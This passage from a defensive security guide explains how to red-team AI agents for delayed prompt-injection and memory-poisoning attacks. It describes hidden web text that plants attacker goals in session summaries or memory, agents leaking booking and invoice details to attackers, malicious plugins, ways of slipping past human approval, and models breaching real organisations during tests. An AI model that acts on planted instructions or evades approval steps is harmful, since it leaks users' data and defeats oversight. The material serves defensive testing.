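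1. The user gives the assistant a link to a web page about national parks, which also contains hidden hostile text.
2. The assistant reads the page and answers the user's question normally.
3. The session ends, and the summary includes the attacker's instructions as if they were one of the session's goals.
4. Several days later, the user books a trip. The assistant makes the booking and also sends its details to the attacker's server, using its tool for reading web pages.

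The assistant behaved well in the first session because the hostile text was aimed at the later model call that writes the summary, not the one that answers the user. A tester could have checked every reply and tool call in that session without finding anything wrong, because the harmful step came after the last reply.

Unit 42 shows the contaminated summary, the later session's instructions and the agent's plan, so its researchers observed every stage after the user submitted the link. They assumed an attacker could trick a user into submitting it. They give no success rate, so the demonstration shows the attack can work but not how reliably.

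The assistant also had little protection, because Unit 42 left Bedrock's filter for prompt attacks switched off. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by switching it on. Unit 42 agrees that the platform itself has no vulnerability and repeats Amazon's assessment, but it doesn't report testing the attack with the filter on. Amazon's claim is worth testing, because filters gave very uneven results in benchmark tests. Both companies also have products to sell, since Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42, offers its own filter.

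Unit 42 used Amazon's default instructions for writing summaries, and says that understanding their structure was key to the attack. The promptware survey would not count this kind of preparation as reconnaissance.

*Beyond Prompt Injection*, a 2026 demonstration by Faizan of the security company Forcepoint, describes planted memory entries that an agent later trusts during unrelated tasks. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* explains his example, which again involves a travel assistant. The attacker creates a web page that ranks well in searches for emergency travel bookings and recommends a fake provider in text that human readers cannot see. The assistant saves the provider as a useful fact and recommends it when the user later asks for travel advice.

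Here a separate program extracts the page's text, both visible and hidden, and passes it to the assistant as plain text, so the model can't tell which parts a human reader would have seen. A developer could presumably drop or label hidden text before the model reads it. Faizan instead proposes scoring each memory entry for risk before the agent relies on it, then rejecting, quarantining or marking the risky ones, or asking the user to confirm them. IT Pro reports every stage from planting to the later recommendation, but gives no success rate. It also names no product, so there is no vendor's fix to assess.

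### Planting in actual use

The best evidence of real use concerns advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The button opens the user's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

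Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different prompts of this kind in links that passed through email. The prompts came from 31 companies, all of them real businesses rather than criminals, in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. One was a security vendor. Many of the companies probably see the practice as a form of search optimisation, which is how the makers of free tools for building such buttons market it.

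These are real attempts to plant content, but Microsoft observed no later stage of an attack in the wild. It doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or whether any later recommendation changed. Microsoft showed that an assistant can save such an instruction by using a fictional website, which then appeared as a trusted source in the assistant's stored memories. It illustrates the harm with a hypothetical finance chief who spends millions on a cloud provider that the assistant had learned to favour.

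Benchmarks can't fill this gap, because their success rates for planted preferences differ widely. Microsoft says the effect varies between assistants and has changed over time. The 50 prompts also can't show how common the practice is, because Microsoft doesn't say how many links it examined.

The search may have missed some attempts. Microsoft advises security teams to look for links to AI assistants whose prompts contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". If its researchers found their examples the same way, they would have missed any prompt that used different words to plant a preference. Their observation that every prompt contained such a command would then partly reflect how they searched.

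These prompts also reach the assistant by an unusual route, as if the user had typed them, so a filter that checks only web pages and other outside content would not examine them. Microsoft lists four further safeguards in its own products: filtering known attack patterns, separating user instructions from outside content, letting users see and delete saved memories, and monitoring for new attacks. Separating instructions from content probably gives little protection here, because the hostile text arrives as an instruction from the user. Microsoft says several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occur, but doesn't say which safeguard stopped them or whether memories saved earlier are still there.

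In a second case of real abuse, the skills marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in January 2026, contained 336 malicious plugins, according to Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. Some posed as trading bots and stole login details. Microsoft doesn't say how many people installed the plugins, or whether the plugins waited for a later request before acting. A plugin that steals a password as soon as it runs has no dormant stage, though it may persist afterward.

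### A year of Microsoft's own tests

In April 2025, Microsoft's AI red team published a taxonomy of how agents fail, based largely on interviews and expected threats. In June 2026, after a year of attacking deployed systems, it revised the taxonomy and added seven categories.

| New category | What the attacker does | Connection with stored or staged attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | Puts instructions in a third-party plugin, tool or prompt template | The content stays installed across sessions |
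| Goal hijacking | Redirects the agent with instructions that look like part of its task | None in particular |
| Trust escalation between agents | Gets a compromised agent to claim an identity or permissions it lacks | Spread to other agents |
| Visual attack on computer-use agents | Hides instructions in what the agent sees on a screen | A route of entry |
| Session context contamination | Introduces data early in a session that biases later steps | Several steps within one session |
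| Plugin and tool-protocol abuse | Puts instructions in a tool's description, or has one tool server override another | A route of entry that can be used again |
| Capability disclosure | Gets the agent to reveal its tools, instructions or memory functions | Reconnaissance |

The first version already included memory poisoning, so it is not among the additions. The closest new category is session context contamination, which covers a single session, so an ordinary multi-turn test could find it if the tester scored the whole conversation. No single step in such an attack looks clearly abnormal, and Microsoft reports that most of the systems it attacked did not monitor behaviour across a full session.

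The red team saw memory poisoning and indirect prompt injection "at high frequency", often together. One successful injection was enough to plant an instruction that the agent carried into later sessions. Because the red team attacked a range of deployed systems, its findings support the view that the demonstrations are not isolated cases. But Microsoft does not report the number of systems, attempts or successes, and professional attackers working with permission may succeed where others would not.

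Microsoft also found reconnaissance far more important than the single case in the promptware survey would suggest. Many of its most damaging attacks depended on first learning specific details of the system, and often the testers only had to ask the agent for them. The two findings are compatible because the survey counts only probing by the injected text, while Microsoft's testers could ask questions themselves. Microsoft's finding is a good reason for developers to test what an agent reveals about its memory, even though few published attacks have a reconnaissance stage.

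Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore users down with repeated requests, took advantage of systems that ask for approval only some of the time, or split an attack into steps too small to seem worth reviewing. In several tests, an attack ran from an outside input to a serious result, such as a data leak, without any human action after the user started the agent.

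In the invoice case, asking the user to approve outgoing email might not stop the attack. On Thursday the agent might ask for permission to "send the invoice and file a copy", and the user would probably agree. Microsoft recommends splitting such combined actions before asking, and writing the request from the actual tool calls instead of the agent's description. The user would then see that the agent wants to send two emails, one of them to an unknown recipient.

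Microsoft advises red-teamers to test complete systems with multi-step attack chains and to follow those chains across whole tasks. It says that testing the model alone will not reveal session context contamination, trust escalation between agents, or attacks that bypass human approval without the user clicking anything.

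## How should a lifecycle test be designed?

Microsoft advises testers to follow attack chains across whole tasks but leaves many practical choices to them. A lifecycle test of the invoice agent has to follow the hostile email from the inbox, through storage, to a later request for an invoice.

### Stores, access and goal

The tester starts by listing everything the agent keeps and who can write to it. For the invoice agent, the list might look like this:

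| Store | Who or what writes to it | How an outsider's text could get in |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | The application, after every turn | In any email or file the agent opens |
| Memory | The memory system, after each session | The same way, if the system judges the text worth keeping |
| Document index | Employees and suppliers who use a shared folder | In an uploaded file |
| Skills | The developer, and the agent after some completed tasks | In the record of a task that included a hostile step |

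Next, the tester writes down what the attacker can do. Here the attacker can send one email but can't read the agent's instructions or edit its memory. MemHarmBench (Wang et al.) sets similar limits, where the attacker controls one piece of outside content or one instruction from a low-privilege collaborator. The attacker's goal is to receive a copy of a customer's invoice. Getting the false preference into memory is a separate, earlier goal, and the tester should measure its success rate separately.

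Before attacking, the tester should have the user openly ask the agent to send an invoice to two addresses. If the agent can't do that, a failed attack doesn't show whether the agent is secure. Li and colleagues excluded tasks that the agent couldn't complete even when the user gave it the attacker's instruction directly.

### Four arms

The tester then runs the same agent under four conditions, or arms.

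| Arm | What is in the inbox | What the user asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The hostile email | An inbox summary and an invoice, in one request |
| Delayed | The hostile email | A summary on Monday, then an invoice in a new session on Thursday |
| No trigger | The hostile email | A summary on Monday, then help with a flight in a new session on Thursday |
| Clean | A harmless email of similar length | The same as in the delayed arm |

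Comparing the delayed arm with the clean arm shows how much of the harm comes from the hostile email. Agents sometimes send things to the wrong person even without an attacker, and the clean arm measures how often.

Comparing the delayed arm with the no-trigger arm shows whether the request for an invoice sets off the attack. If the agent also emails the attacker while booking a flight, the attack doesn't need that trigger. The no-trigger arm also shows what remains after an apparently harmless week. When Li and colleagues planted instructions for an agent's memory, 51.8% of runs across seven models ended with an updated memory but no successful attack in that session.

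The immediate arm is the matched baseline. The user makes the same two requests and the email has the same wording as in the delayed arm, so the main difference is that the delayed attack has to pass through storage and a new session.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent sends the copy in 10 of 50 delayed runs, 2 of 50 immediate runs and none of the others. Then the email probably causes the leaks and the invoice request triggers them. A single-request test would have found far fewer leaks.

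To keep these comparisons fair, the tester has to delete the hostile email before Thursday, or the agent might read it again. Wang and colleagues remove the attack content before the second session and use a program to check that the attacker's chosen value appears nowhere in the new inputs.

Second, every run should continue to Thursday, even if the tester finds nothing in memory on Monday. In their main benchmark, Wang and colleagues continued a run only after confirming that the agent had kept the hostile rule, but in their smaller experiments they always continued. In their experiment with hostile images and matching text, there were six cases in each attacked condition where the agent later made the attacker's choice even though the memory check had found no stored rule. The check may have missed a stored rule, or the hostile content may have reached the agent another way. Some of these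 choices could also be due to chance, since agents made the same choice in 2.5% of clean runs.

### Boundaries, delays and harmless memory

A new session can carry over more than memory, as it did in the main MemHarmBench tests. In later experiments, Wang and colleagues copied only approved memory files into the new session, leaving behind the conversation history, attachments and workspace edits. The invoice tester could carry everything over to see what happens in the product, and copy one store at a time to find out which store is responsible.

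The test should include at least one short delay and one long one. In Yang and colleagues' mixed-task trajectories, attacks on four of the five memory systems succeeded less often after thirty sessions than in the first ten. For the fifth, Letta, the success rate stayed around 15% throughout. A test that ended after a few sessions would not have shown this difference.

Calendar time may also matter. If the product deletes memories after 30 days, running twenty sessions in an afternoon won't show what happens on day 31, so the tester would have to move the test system's clock forward.

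In some runs, the later request has to be relevant to the planted content. Wang and colleagues planted a rule promoting one candidate in a ranking and varied how well that candidate fitted the user's request. A better fit raised the attack's success rate by 20 to 25 percentage points. When the user asked for an unrelated summary, the rate was at most 5%, although switching tasks also changed what counted as success.

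Because a populated memory can weaken an attack, the tester should use both an empty store and one with a realistic history, keeping that history the same in every run. *Keep It InMind* (2026), a benchmark for ordinary memory use, does this by replaying 47 fixed sessions and changing only the fact under test, which it adds at the end of the ninth session. For the invoice agent, the tester would replay several weeks of ordinary office work and put the hostile email at the same point each time.

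### Scoring the action and the user's task

Thursday's score should come from the recipients and attachments in each email call, checked against what the test mail server received. Monday's score should come from comparing copies of the memory store made before and after the session.

The tester also has to check whether the customer received the right invoice, because an agent that sends no email would resist every attack in this test but be useless. A more resistant agent isn't necessarily less useful, though. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-Flash completed nearly the same share of user tasks (65.2% and 66.0%), but attacks succeeded 55.6% of the time against Gemini-3-Flash and 11.2% of the time against Qwen3.5-Flash.

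An attack can also disrupt the user's task, which might reveal the attack. When Yang and colleagues improved their hostile texts, task completion fell from 69% to 54% with Letta and from 72% to 61% with A-MEM. It rose from 66% to 74% with Memora, so a more effective attack doesn't always disrupt the agent's work.

A test should score the attack and the user's task separately. Wang and colleagues judge the task only on requirements unrelated to the value the attacker wants to change, because otherwise every successful attack would also count as a failed task. They also report how often the outcomes occur together. Among indirect attacks where the agent had kept the rule, the agent made the attacker's choice, formally completed the task and showed no visible irregularity in its behaviour in 55.7% of runs. Separate averages can't give this figure, because if attacks succeed in 60% of runs and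 tasks are completed in 60%, both could happen in anything from 20% to 60% of runs.

### The removal test

Testers run a removal test to find out whether the planted entry caused the leak and whether deleting it would end the problem. Answering each question requires a different starting point for the test.

To test the cause, the tester goes back to a copy of the store from just before Thursday's request:

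1. Repeat the request several times with the store unchanged.
2. Delete only the false preference and repeat the request the same number of times.
3. Compare the two leak rates.

Testers can easily forget to repeat the test with the preference still there before deleting it. An agent that leaked once may not leak again even with the preference in place, so a clean result after deletion could be luck. If the agent leaks in eight of ten repeats with the preference and in none without it, the preference is very probably the cause.

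To test the clean-up, the tester starts with the memory store as it was after Thursday's leak, when the system may already have copied Monday's entry. The tester deletes that entry, asks for another invoice, and checks whether the agent still sends out a copy of the invoice. The tester also searches everything written since Monday, first for the attacker's address and then for entries that mean the same thing as the deleted one. The second search is needed because an entry such as "invoices also go to the archive" contains no address but could still lead the agent to one stored elsewhere.

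If the leak continues after the tester has deleted every copy found, the next step is to restore the whole memory store to its state before Monday. If the leak then stops, the tester missed something in memory. If it doesn't, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in the conversation history or a skill.

### How many runs

Ken Huang notes in an article by the security company ReversingLabs that an agent can take different actions when given identical inputs. The tester therefore has to repeat each run.

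If an attack never succeeds in *n* independent runs, the highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 100 runs, this is about 3%. For 50 runs it is about 6%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 runs.

When some attacks succeed, the Wilson interval gives a reasonable range. If *q* is the observed success rate and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

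(*q* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Ten successful attacks in 50 runs give an observed rate of 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 33%. A developer who reduces the count from ten to seven therefore can't conclude much from the drop.

Comparing two arms takes more runs than many testers might expect. With 50 runs per arm, a test would usually detect a rise from 10% to 40%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% four times out of five takes about 200 runs per arm.

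These formulas assume independent runs. Fifty runs of one email show how reliably that email works, but not how well another wording would do. If the tester uses several wordings, with *m* runs of each, the effective sample size is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*),

where *r* is the correlation between runs of the same wording. With five wordings, ten runs of each and a correlation of 0.2, 50 runs are worth about 18 independent ones. More wordings with fewer repeats would usually be a better use of the same money. Even large benchmarks have this problem. MemHarmBench has 3,456 runs, but they come from 288 cases built from 24 templates, and Wang and colleagues warn that their intervals treat the runs as independent.

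Using the same cases in both arms lets the tester count the cases where the result changed. In Wang and colleagues' comparison of well-fitting and poorly fitting candidates, one agent switched to the attacker's choice in 36 matched cases and away from it in six. If fit made no difference, the two numbers should have been about equal.

### What a full test costs

The number of runs grows quickly. Three attack strategies, three stores and five delays make 45 combinations. With 50 runs per combination, the delayed arm alone needs 2,250 runs.

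If the delays are zero, two, four, ten and twenty unrelated sessions, running every trajectory separately would take 20,700 sessions, including the planting and trigger sessions. The tester can save almost half of these by replacing each set of five trajectories with one long trajectory, copying the agent's state at each of the five points, and sending the trigger to each copy. Wang and colleagues used this method for their three delays. The invoice test would then need 450 long trajectories and 11,700 sessions. At one minute per session, that is about eight days of computing, though many runs can go in parallel. Results for different delays would share a starting point, so the tester should analyse them as matched cases.

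The immediate arm is much cheaper because it has no store or delay to vary. Three strategies need only 150 runs.

Few developers need the full grid. A single-turn scan, which can cost less than a dollar, is a better use of money when an agent keeps nothing for later requests, or when outsiders' text can't reach what it keeps. It also makes sense early in development. If an agent forwards invoices whenever a prompt tells it to, the developer can find and fix that without testing the later stages of an attack.

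A useful middle option for an agent with memory is to run only Monday's session 50 times and inspect the memory store after each run. If the false preference appears after 40 of the runs, the developer already has something to fix. If it never appears, the tester has learned that these emails rarely get the false preference into memory, but not how the agent would treat one that was stored.

For a larger test, a pilot can help the tester choose which cells to run more. Ten runs for each of the nine combinations of strategy and store, all with the same delay, take 90 trajectories. The tester can then run 50 or more in the cells with the most leaks, and in any cell where a successful attack would be especially harmful, such as one that changes a customer's bank details. The pilot can't show that a cell is safe, because zero successes in ten runs is still consistent with a true rate of about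 26%. The final rates should come only from new runs. The cell with the highest rate in a small pilot probably ranked there partly by chance, so including the pilot runs would make its rate look too high.

### Published guidance

Existing guidance explains the need for lifecycle tests better than how to design them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) recommends that security teams test full agent workflows as well as isolated model behaviour. An independent summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, lists the guide's 12 threat categories. One covers memory, including poisoning and leaks between sessions, and others cover poisoned knowledge bases and actions that investigators can't trace. The summary also refers readers to *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* from NIST, the US standards institute.

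According to the summary, the guide divides the work into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. Its suggested measures include the share of attempts that succeed, the time taken to contain a weakness, and the number of undetected harmful actions. All three would be useful in the invoice test, but none distinguishes storing the false preference from acting on it.

Pillar Security's *Untested Memory Persistence Attacks* treats the lack of cross-session tests as a risk in itself. In its example, an attacker poisons a shared document index, which affects every later session, but the red team has tested only single sessions. It recommends testing across session boundaries and checking memory contents over time.

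In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) approach the problem from the organisation's side. Like Shah and Kathrotia, they propose a record that links each action to its source, but theirs also includes the permission used. They also assign responsibility for each kind of check, which is unnecessary in the research benchmarks.

A developer needs both the benchmarks, which help most with controls and scoring, and the guidance, which helps more with deciding who should run the test and how often.

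### Isolation and clean-up

A successful attack in the test must not send a real invoice. The tester can use invented customers, a separate account without production passwords, and a mail server that records messages without delivering them. The network should block every connection the test doesn't need, because the agent might find a route nobody planned for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

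Wang and colleagues took similar precautions, running agents in containers with invented identities and records. Simulation is especially important for actions the tester can't undo. Darapaneni and colleagues point out, for example, that a recalled email may already have been read.

Each run should start from a saved copy of the whole system, including memory, history, the document index, skills and the mailbox. Restoring that copy is safer than deleting the hostile entries one by one, since the tester may not find them all. If the model provider stores some of the history or memory, the tester needs a new account or a reliable way to reset the old one.

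Running the four arms in random order also tests the clean-up between runs. If the attacker's address turns up in a clean run, something has survived from an earlier run. A tester who did all the clean runs first would miss these leftovers because no attack would have run yet.

### When to run the test again

The Cloud Security Alliance calls for continuous red-teaming, and Darapaneni and colleagues call for an assessment before each deployment or major update. Neither requires repeating the whole test every time. A tester who has kept copies of the store made after Monday's session can check many changes by rerunning only part of the test.

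| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| The agent uses a new model | Thursday's session from the saved copies, and Monday's too if the agent decides what to remember |
| The memory system searches differently or loads more entries | Thursday's session from the saved copies |
| The memory system extracts, merges or deletes entries differently | Everything from Monday on |
| Outsiders can write to a new source, such as a shared mailbox | A new planting test for that source |
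| The agent gets a new tool or permission | Thursday's session, with goals that use it |
| The developer adds a filter or an approval step | The delayed and clean arms, with attack texts adapted to the new defence |

Old copies become less useful as the product changes, because a new memory system might never have produced the entries in them. A provider may also update a model without the developer changing anything. Repeating a few delayed and clean runs on a regular schedule could reveal a large change in behaviour, but so few runs would not detect small changes.
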